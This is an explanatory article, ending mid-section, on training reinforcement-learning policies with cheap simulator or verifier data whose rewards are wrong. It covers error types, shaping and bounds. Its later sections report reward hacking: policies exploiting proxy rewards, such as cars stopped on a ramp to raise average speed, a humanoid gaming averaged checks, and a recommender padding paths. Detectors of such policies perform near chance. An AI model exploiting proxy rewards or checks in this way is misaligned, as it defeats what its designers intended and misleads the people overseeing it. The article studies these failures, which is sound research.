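# Reinforcement learning from cheap auxiliary data with misspecified rewards

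## Why policies are trained on cheap data, and how its reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. This usually takes a great many trials. When trials are expensive, as with a physical robot, engineers often add trials from a cheaper source, such as a physics simulator or a program that marks answers automatically. The cheaper source may behave differently from the setting where the system will be used, and its reward may be noisy, biased or even the reverse of what the designer wants. Researchers study how these errors affect the learned behaviour and how to benefit from the cheap trials despite them.

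### One robot, four attempts per update

In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm, a common research robot, to pick up a small cube and lift it to a fixed point about 20 cm above the table. Before each update to its behaviour, the arm made four real attempts of 60 actions each, for a total of 240 actions, or 48 seconds of motion at five actions a second. For the same update, a simulator ran 8,192 copies of the task in parallel for 20 actions each, for a total of 163,840 actions. The real arm is the target environment, the expensive one in which the system has to do well, and the simulator is the cheap environment.

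At every step, the arm's software has a description of the situation, called the state. The state here is 42 numbers, including the joint angles, the cube's position and whether the gripper is holding the cube. The software uses the state to choose an action, which is five numbers that control the gripper's movement along three axes, its rotation, and its opening and closing. The policy, the rule for choosing an action from a state, is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. During training, the policy assigns probabilities to actions instead of always choosing the same one for a given state, so the arm tries slightly different movements, some of which work better than others.

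The reward is a number for each step. For the cube task it is

$$r = 1-\tanh(5d_{\text{reach}}) + g\,[2-\tanh(5d_{\text{goal}})] + p\,[1-\tanh(5\lVert\dot q\rVert)].$$

$d_{\text{reach}}$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance from the cube to the goal, and $\lVert\dot q\rVert$ is the overall speed of the joints. The flag $g$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is 1 while the cube is within 5 cm of the goal and 0 otherwise. Since tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, the first term rewards approaching the cube, the second rewards holding and carrying it, and the third rewards slowing down on arrival. On full success, the reward is 5 instead of these terms.

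A run's return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount γ sets how much less: at the value used for the arm, 0.8, a reward one second away (five steps) counts for about a third of an immediate one. Training tries to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which a small change to θ raises $J$ fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real arm, but Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 estimates it from $N$ sampled runs:

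$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\bigl(G_{i,t}-b(s_{i,t})\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}), \qquad G_{i,t}=\sum_{l=t}^{H-1}\gamma^{\,l-t}r_{i,l}.$$

The index $i$ counts runs and $t$ counts steps, up to the run length $H$. The state, action and reward at that step are $s_{i,t}$, $a_{i,t}$ and $r_{i,t}$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. $G_{i,t}$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The baseline $b(s)$ is usually an estimate of the return to expect from that state. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The formula therefore makes actions more likely when a better return than expected followed them, and less likely when a worse one did. The baseline does not shift the estimate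 on average, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own choices, a point that *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) uses for constant baselines. (The arm itself learned with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a later algorithm that keeps this core and limits how far one update can move the policy.)

The estimate is unbiased, so over endless repetitions it averages to the true gradient, but a single estimate from a few attempts can be far off. Suppose a policy chooses between two grips with equal probability, grip A succeeds 60% of the time and grip B 40%, and success earns a reward of 1. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing A, and leave out the baseline. The true gradient is 0.05, so following it makes A more likely. One attempt yields an estimate of +0.5 if A succeeds, −0.5 if B succeeds, and 0 if the grip fails.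 Averaged over four attempts, the estimate has the wrong sign 26% of the time and is exactly zero another 26%. Over 8,192 attempts, its standard error falls to about 0.004, and it almost never has the wrong sign.

Real policies have many more parameters and much longer runs, and in the worst case the variance of the gradient estimate grows exponentially with the length of a run, according to *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained policies on a simulated humanoid and compared a near-exact gradient, computed from ten million state-action pairs, with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual batch at the time. The estimates correlated poorly with the near-exact gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The policies still improved,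 but learning can fail when data is scarcer. When Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained another simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground using only target data, its return fell to near zero once they cut the number of parallel target environments from the usual 4,096 to 32.

More runs reduce this kind of noise, and a simulator can supply them. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which interactions have no real-world consequences, so an engineer can run many copies at once, reset any of them to a chosen state, and try several outcomes from the same state and action. With a physical arm, this is either impossible or slow, and it requires a person to put the cube back.

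Adding simulator data made a large difference on the robot arm. Training started from a policy that succeeded almost every time in simulation but only 40% of the time on the real robot. After 80 updates, which took a little over an hour of real motion, policies trained only on real attempts averaged 55% success, with individual runs ranging from 30% to 70%. Policies that also used the simulator averaged 91.7%, with runs ranging from 90% to 95%. Three training runs per method is a small sample, though the two ranges do not overlap.

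### Wrong dynamics and wrong reward

The starting policy failed in six of ten attempts on the real robot. The simulator and the robot used the same reward formula, so the formula did not cause these failures. Friction and controller stiffness differed between the two. The robot's camera also lost sight of the cube so often that about 69% of training steps lacked a valid position for it, while the simulator always supplied the exact position.

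A Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a task, specifies the dynamics and the reward separately. It consists of the states, the actions, the starting states, the discount, the transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ (the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$), and the reward $R(s,a,s')$. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) lets the target and cheap environments differ only in their transition probabilities and reward. The dynamics are wrong when the same action in the same state leads somewhere else in the simulator than in the target environment. The reward is wrong when the simulator scores the same step, with the same outcome, differently from how the designer would. Even a simulator with flawless physics may reward touching the cube when the designer wanted it lifted.

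The true reward is the score that expresses what the designer wants in the target environment. The proxy reward is the score available on cheap data, and it is misspecified if it differs from the true reward. Much of the work on moving policies from simulation to reality ignores this possibility. For example, *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) assumes that the simulator and the real world share a reward function and differ only in their transitions. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows either the reward function or the transitions to differ.

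*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer division, adding gaps in what the policy observes (the arm's obstructed camera would be one) and in what its actions do. The paper applies this scheme to language models that operate software tools. There is a transition gap if a simulated tool always responds immediately but the real one sometimes times out, and a reward gap if the training score counts only accuracy but deployment also takes time and money. The paper also points out that one gap can lead to others. For example, a delayed action changes the outcome, and therefore the reward, even if the reward formula is correct. Comparing total scores in the two environments therefore won't show which error is present. To find out, one has to score the same recorded steps with both rewards.

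Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put the separation into a bound. For a fixed policy and deterministic dynamics, the return in the true environment and the return in a model of it differ by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad C=\frac{\kappa L_r}{1-\kappa L_f}, \qquad \kappa=\gamma(1+L_\pi).$$

The largest error in any single step is $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ for the reward and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ for the next state. The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ measure how sharply the reward, the dynamics and the policy respond to small changes in their inputs. These constants and the discount determine $C$, the weight of the dynamics error, and the bound requires $\kappa L_f<1$. Reward errors add up, so with a discount γ of 0.8, an error of at most 0.1 per step can shift the return by at most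 0.5. Dynamics errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's misplaced state. The bound held in all 525 test cases but was very loose, with a median gap of about one sixty-fifth of what it permits. It also covers only the return of one given policy. Which policy training will favour depends on where the reward errors fall, so it is hard to predict from the size of the largest error.

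### Four kinds of reward error

Two of the arm's possible moves are lifting the cube, which has a true reward of 3, and pushing it along the table, which has a true reward of 1. A proxy reward can differ from the true reward $r$ in the following ways.

| Error | Proxy reward | Score for lifting | Score for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | $r+\varepsilon$, where ε averages zero for every state and action | 2 or 4, equally often | 0 or 2, equally often |
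| Constant or scaling error | $\alpha r+\beta$ with α > 0 (here α = 2, β = 1) | 7 | 3 |
| Error that depends on state or action | $r+e(s,a)$ (here 3 extra for pushing) | 3 | 4 |
| Inversion | $-r$, or a reward that tends to be high where $r$ is low | −3 | −1 |

Zero-mean noise in the reward adds variance to the REINFORCE estimate without biasing it, and Timor and colleagues show that this added variance shrinks as the number of runs grows. A developer on a fixed budget can therefore choose between many noisy scores and a few exact ones. Averaging does not remove the other errors in the reward. A constant or scaling error amounts to a change of units, so lifting still scores higher than pushing.

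Reward errors that depend on the state or action are the most varied. If a simulator counts any closed gripper as a grasp, the cube formula gives the holding bonus even when the gripper is empty. The usual worry is that a bad output gets a high proxy reward, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors of this kind are harmless and a few even speed up learning.

A single mistake in a formula can invert a reward. If the cube reward used $\tanh(5d_{\text{reach}})$ instead of $1-\tanh(5d_{\text{reach}})$, that term would give the arm more reward the further it stayed from the cube. As a stress test, Liu, Neary and colleagues gave the cheap environment the exact negative of the target's reward. An exact inversion is technically an action-dependent error with $e=-2r$, but it deserves its own name because a reward that is reliably wrong still carries information about the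 right one.

Cheap rewards can come from automatic checkers, or verifiers, as well as from simulators. When developers train a language model to solve problems, the state is the prompt with the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A verifier scores the result by comparing the final answer with a key or by running a program against tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute the appeal of such rewards partly to their being cheap to compute and needing no human annotation. In plain question answering, the dynamics are exact because adding a word to a text works the same way in training as in use, so reward error is unusually well isolated. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", an error that depends on the form of the answer and that a model can learn to avoid. If a checker instead flipped one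 mark in ten at random, right answers would receive 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. This error combines noise and scaling, and the model could not influence it by changing its wording.

### Three uses of cheap data

How much a reward error matters depends on how the cheap data are used. The most direct approach adds them to the objective, so the policy learns to collect the proxy reward along with the true one. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues ran this kind of pooled training as a comparison on simulated walking robots, counting every step equally. With batches like the arm's, simulated steps would carry more than 99.8% of the weight. Other methods first adjust the proxy, for example by penalizing simulated steps that look unlikely in the target environment, and then train on the adjusted score, so any error the adjustment misses stays in the objective.

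Cheap data can also be used only for its transitions. A record of state, action and next state is evidence of how the environment behaves, whatever reward was recorded with it. Timor and colleagues therefore budget for transition samples and reward samples separately, and they cite earlier work on reward-free exploration, which collects transitions first and uses a reward only for planning. If the recorded reward is wrong in a known way, a developer can replace it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses the rates at which each true reward turns into each observed one to construct a surrogate that equals the true reward on average.

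The remaining approach uses cheap data only to reduce noise in the gradient estimate and keeps the proxy reward out of the objective. Multi-fidelity policy gradients, the method behind the arm's 91.7%, do this with a control variate, a correlated quantity with a well-estimated mean that cancels some of the noise in the real runs. In the REINFORCE version, even an exactly inverted reward can help if the learning signals from the two environments are correlated, positively or negatively.

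## How each kind of reward error changes the policy that is learned

Write the proxy reward as $\hat r = r + e$, the true reward plus an error. If the dynamics are right, the return of any run under the proxy is its true return plus the discounted sum of its errors, and the policy gradient splits in the same way:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\hat r}(\theta)=\nabla_\theta J_r(\theta)+\nabla_\theta J_e(\theta).$$

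Here $J_e$ is the expected return the policy would earn if the error were its only reward. Training on the proxy therefore trains the policy on both the true reward and the error. If every policy collects the same amount of error, $\nabla_\theta J_e$ is zero and the expected update is correct. If some behaviours collect more error than others, the updates favour them, whether or not they do the task.

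### Zero-mean noise

When the error averages zero for every state and action, it adds nothing to any policy's expected return, so $J_e$ is zero for all θ and the expected gradient is exactly the true one. In the REINFORCE formula, each noise term multiplies a factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ that depends only on the run's states and actions. The noise still averages zero once those are fixed, so the product does too. The condition has to hold for each state and action separately. For example, noise that averages +1 for pushing the cube and −1 for lifting it may average zero overall, but it still makes pushing more rewarding relative to lifting. The errors of a checker that outputs only "right" or "wrong" cannot meet the condition, because they can only raise the reward for a wrong answer and lower it for a right one.

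Noise does add variance to the gradient estimate. In the earlier example of the two grips, where the true gradient was 0.05, the estimate from one attempt has a variance of 0.1225. If the scorer randomly adds +1 or −1 to every reward, the average estimate stays at 0.05, but its variance rises to 0.3725, so training needs about three times as many attempts for the same precision.

In long runs, the scorer's noise can matter much less than the randomness of the runs themselves. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) bounds the variance of a return estimate from one run by

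$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

for rewards of at most 1 and reward noise of variance $\sigma^2$. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, the first term is 9,900 and the second is 100, so noise as large as the reward itself adds about 1% to the worst case. In a task with more predictable runs, its share is larger.

*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained policies for four simulated robots on a learned estimate of the reward, which smooths out noise. Each reward was replaced, with probability ε, by a random number between −1 and 1. Since these numbers average zero, the expected reward becomes $(1-\varepsilon)r$, so the replacement scales down the true reward and adds noise. Training on the estimate beat the better of two PPO baselines. At ε = 0.4, the average gain was 557%, but one robot's gain of 2,044% accounts for most of that,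 and the other three gained between 35% and 110%. With no noise, the learned estimate made results about 8% worse.

### Constant offsets and the length of an episode

Multiplying the reward by a positive α multiplies the expected gradient by α, which amounts to a different learning rate. Adding a constant β to every step of a run of fixed length $H$ adds

$$\beta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1})=\beta\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

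to the return. This amount is the same whatever the policy does, so the expected gradient doesn't change. The variance can. In the grip example, adding 1 to every reward raises the variance of a single estimate from 0.1225 to 0.6225 if the formula has no baseline. A baseline that tracks the expected return absorbs the offset and removes the extra variance.

When an algorithm learns the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly, a constant offset in the reward changes how much the agent explores. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), the offset is equivalent to starting the value estimates from a different level. A negative offset makes untried actions look good by comparison, so the agent explores more, while a positive one makes it keep to actions it has already tried. The offset doesn't change which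 policy is best, but it may change how quickly the agent finds it.

The offset is no longer harmless when the policy can affect how long an episode lasts. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the offset adds $\beta(1-\gamma^{T})/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. For example, a robot might earn 1 for finishing a job, which takes 10 steps and ends the episode. If it doesn't finish, the episode ends after 100 steps. With an offset of 0.05 per step and no discounting, finishing the job earns 1.5 and idling earns 5. A negative offset favours shorter episodes instead. If a walking robot's true reward is 1 for each step it stays upright, and falling ends the episode, an offset of −1.5 per step makes falling over immediately the best policy.

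Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the best policy when the agent can end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes an example with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. When every reward is +1, the best policy is to stay in the first two states, but subtracting 2 from every reward makes each one −1, and the best policy is then to end the episode.

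Such offsets are easy to introduce by accident. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that when developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of single steps, any two functions that differ by a constant fit the data equally well, so the offset is arbitrary. A similar problem arises in imitation learning, where one common method trains a classifier $D$ to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and uses $\log D$, which is never positive, as the agent's reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents trained on this reward failed in tasks that could end in several ways, because ending early avoided further negative rewards. The paper traces the bias to an implicit reward of zero after the episode ends. If the offset also continued after the end, every policy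 would again collect the same total from it.

Episode length can also dominate training because it is easy to learn. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender to lead users towards a chosen item through a path of up to ten intermediate items, with a simulated user supplying the reward. Under each of three reward measures, an additional item raised the reward on average. Within a few hundred updates, the policy produced nearly identical paths of maximum length for everyone. In a simplified model where the policy stops with probability $p$ at each step, they proved that gradient training drives $p$ steadily to zero whenever a further step adds reward on average. They acknowledge that the best paths may be long, but the policy learned to extend paths before it learned which items to put in them. Subtracting the average reward per step removed the incentive to lengthen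 paths and improved the final results.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

An error that varies with the state or action usually changes which policy is best. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal and added a reward for driving towards it, without a penalty for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduce the failure with a row of states in which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal gives a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together give 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If each move back also gives a penalty of 3, the two moves give 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

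The repaired bonus is an example of potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

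because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the policy doesn't choose its starting state. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen notes, this protects near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

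Once the potential's end-of-episode term is removed, the shaped return in REINFORCE from step $t$ onwards is $G_t-\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. The expected gradient is therefore correct throughout training, and a potential close to each state's true value also reduces variance.

For tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every terminal state, a standard condition given by Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Without it, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ rewards the agent for the state it is in when time runs out. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this can change the best policy whenever training cuts runs to a finite length. The size of the leftover term depends on the discount factor. After 60 steps, the length of one attempt by the robot arm,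 the term is 55% of the final potential at γ = 0.99 and about a millionth of it at the arm's γ of 0.8.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from positive scaling, any other transformation of the reward can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. An engineer who knows the environment may be able to show that a particular error is harmless there, but there is no general guarantee.

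### The cost of a small error

Suppose that the dynamics are right and that the proxy is never off by more than ε in any state and action. As in the earlier bound, the two returns of a given policy then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the proxy, and write $V_r(\pi)$ for the return of π under reward $r$. The loss from using $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

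$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V_r(\pi^*)-V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\le\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)}+\underbrace{V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-V_r(\hat\pi)}_{\le\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the proxy. The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100, so an error of 5% of the reward range can reduce the return by up to 10% of the maximum.

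As an example of the worst case, suppose one action truly earns 0.55 at every step and another earns 0.45. If the proxy underrates the first by 0.05 and overrates the second by 0.05, they tie at 0.50, and breaking the tie in favour of the second loses 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. The factor of 2 comes from these two opposite errors. Most errors lose less reward, because an error cancels out when both policies collect it equally often. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves a bound for the same situation, where the best policy for one reward is evaluated under another. The bound uses how the two policies move through the environment.

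A small average reward error is a much weaker guarantee than a small error everywhere. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, bound the gap for one policy by its average reward error divided by $1-\gamma$, plus a term for wrong dynamics. The average is over the states and actions that this policy visits. A proxy reward can be accurate on 99% of the recorded data but badly wrong on a few steps, and training can produce a policy that visits those steps repeatedly.

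Dann and colleagues also measured the effect with simulators that learned both dynamics and reward from data. When a policy trained to maximize reward had collected the data, new policies trained only in the resulting simulator failed in three of four control tasks. When the data came from a policy that targeted the simulator's errors, new policies came close to the best possible return in all four. The comparison shows that the choice of where to measure the simulator's errors affects how well new policies perform, though it doesn't separate reward errors from dynamics errors.

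### Inverted rewards and pooled data

If the proxy is exactly $-r$, its gradient is exactly the negative of the true one, and the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward. Suppose pooled training puts weight $1-w$ on the target gradient and $w$ on the cheap one. With equal dynamics and an exactly inverted reward, the expected update is

$$(1-w)\,\nabla J+w\,(-\nabla J)=(1-2w)\,\nabla J.$$

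At $w=1/2$ the real and auxiliary gradients cancel, so the expected update is zero. If every sample counts equally, this happens with one auxiliary sample per real one. With 100 auxiliary samples per real one, $w$ is 100/101 and the expected update is −0.98 times the true gradient, so the policy gets worse almost as fast as it would have improved with the true reward.

Most proxies are only partly wrong, and some weight on them may be worthwhile. Consider one component of the gradient. Let the target estimate be unbiased with variance $v$, and let the cheap estimate have a bias $b$ and negligible variance, since it averages over so many samples. The mean squared error of the pooled estimate is

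$$(1-w)^2v+w^2b^2,$$

which is smallest at $w=v/(b^2+v)$. Take $v=0.4$:

| Bias of the cheap estimate | Best weight on cheap data | Error at that weight | Error with target data only | Error with cheap data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1 |
| $b=3$ | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 9 |

With a bias of 1, pooling removes a bit more than a quarter of the error. With a bias of 3, it removes about 4%, and a developer who sets the weight too high can easily add more error than that. More cheap data doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply. Extra samples only bring the estimate from cheap data closer to the wrong value, $\nabla J+b$. If the developer counts every sample equally, adding cheap samples also pushes $w$ towards 1 and the error towards $b^2$. More target data reduces the error by lowering $v$, which also lowers the best weight for the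 cheap data.

The formula has two weaknesses in practice. It requires the bias, which a developer can only estimate by comparing the two sources. It also minimizes squared error, which doesn't ensure an update in the right direction. In the grip example with four real attempts, $v$ is about 0.031, and exactly reversing the 0.05 gradient gives a bias of −0.1. The formula then sets the weight to 0.75, which changes the expected update from 0.05 to −0.025. This is the wrong direction, even though the pooled estimate is closer to the true gradient on average because it barely varies. Over many updates, the noise in unbiased estimates largely cancels, while a bias shifts every update in the same direction.

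### Larger networks and sudden drops

The ε bound compares the best policies under two rewards, but training may never find the best policy under the proxy. A stronger learner may find the behaviour that gains the most reward from the proxy's errors when a weaker one would miss it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on each proxy, and scored the policies by the true reward. For each proxy, they varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

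| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| | | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| | | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| | | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID restrictions | Low economic, health and political costs | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
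| | | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points and smooth flight | Penalizes jerky flight too little | No | No |
| | Game score | Survival, with a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost of treatment | Low health risk | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The policy controlled some of the cars, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Large networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, then never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the people on the ramp stayed stuck and the average commute grew much longer. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so a trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted it. Pan and colleagues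 called such changes phase transitions.

The insulin policies changed gradually. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the treatment cost more overall. Whether this is a failure depends on the patient, since a wealthy one might prefer the proxy's policy.

Finer control over actions and longer training also affected the true reward. In the traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, when the proxy's penalty for jerky flight was too small, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm there. With four of the nine proxies, the true reward did not drop as networks grew. In the Riverraid task with a penalty for shooting,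 larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including several that led to bad policies. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

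### A humanoid trained on four kinds of proxy

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid over 13,500 rounds of PPO and looked for failures in four proxies used in its training: the reward, the rule that decides when to make training harder, the tests, and the reference motions the robot had to copy.

The reward for following a speed command was $\exp(-\lVert c-v\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, where $c$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ the actual one. This curve is flat at its peak. With σ = 0.5, a robot told to stand still that drifts at 0.2 m/s still receives 0.85 out of 1, and for small drifts the lost reward grows only with the square of the speed. If drifting makes balancing even slightly easier, with a benefit proportional to speed, some drift is optimal. The robot did creep forward whenever the command was zero. A penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between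 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. For training on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every step, but the logged statistics were better than the corrected policy's, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls of 2.8% against 5.3%.

To teach the robot to lift one leg, the training program increased the height of the motion whenever the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, even though the hip that should have lifted the leg was missing its target by about 1.03 radians (59°) and the robot was keeping both feet on the ground. The average was low because the other nine or so joints were accurate. The program raised the height seven times, about as fast as its rate limit allowed, and the error check never blocked an increase. Bora recommends checking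 the largest error of any moving joint and whether the foot has left the ground.

Two of the tests were also misleading. During training, the foot appeared to reach 61–69% of its target height, but only because random variation in the robot's actions tipped it onto its toe. Without that variation, the foot didn't lift at all. In a balance test, all the simulated robots started together and were pushed sideways at the same moment of their stride. A 0.5 m/s push knocked over 88% of them, but a 2.0 m/s push from the same side knocked over only 50%. Testing more robots this way would not have corrected the error. After Bora randomized the timing of the pushes, 3% of walking robots fell at 0.5 m/s and 47% at 2.0 m/s.

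The reference motion for the leg lift put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot that copied it would fall. Seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration failed to produce a one-legged stance. Leaning the supporting leg by 20° reduced the offset to 2 cm, and simply playing back the corrected motion then kept the other foot off the ground throughout.

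Bora trained the policy in four stages, which added standing and torso control, faster walking, quick arm movements, and finally leg motions. The average score for following speed commands was 0.760, 0.717, 0.758 and 0.733 at the end of the successive stages. These scores are hard to compare because the difficulty changed between stages. At one boundary, the maximum commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s because the saved file didn't include it, and it stayed there for 2,000 rounds. The result for quick arm movements was clearer. After the third stage, the robot drifted 0.14 metres during the fastest sequence, down from 0.37. All of these results come from one researcher's simulations with a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training), so they illustrate how such failures can happen but can't show how common they are.

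### States for which nobody designed a reward

So far the reward error has been a difference between two scores for the same state. Wrong dynamics can also lead to states that never occur in the target environment, for which the true reward is undefined. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrated this with a simple video game in which a ship shoots at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 from the reward, a hit in the centre of a target adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. The program learned to predict each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of surrounding pixels, and planned its moves by simulating the game with these predictions.

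In one version, the patch was too small to show both the top of a target and the bullet beneath it, so when a bullet struck, the program predicted a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game. A hand-written reward function checked for the exact shape of an explosion, didn't find it, and returned 0. Hits therefore earned no reward in the simulated games, and planning failed. The reward function was correct on every real screen, which is the usual standard, but for planning it should have counted the garbled screen as a hit.

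Talvitie's solution was to run the real game and the learned model side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward function to assign each *simulated* screen the reward that the real game gave at that moment. For deterministic environments, and action sequences chosen without looking at the state, the error in the predicted return is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\bigr|,$$

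where $s_t$ is the real state and $z_t$ the simulated one. The bound has no separate term for wrong dynamics. A simulator may predict the wrong screens and still be useful for planning if the sequence of rewards is right.

In the version with small patches, planning with a reward function trained this way and a dynamics model also trained on its own simulated screens worked about as well as planning with a perfect model. The same dynamics model failed with the hand-written reward and did poorly with a reward learned only from real screens. Copying the true reward formula exactly into a flawed simulator can therefore be the wrong choice. Scoring recorded real steps with both rewards would not reveal the problem, because the two agree on every real step.

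## When an automatic checker gives the wrong reward

A verifier that marks a language model's responses 1 for right or 0 for wrong can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Training can succeed despite both kinds of error, because the model learns from how the marks for right responses compare with those for wrong ones.

### Two error rates and Youden's index

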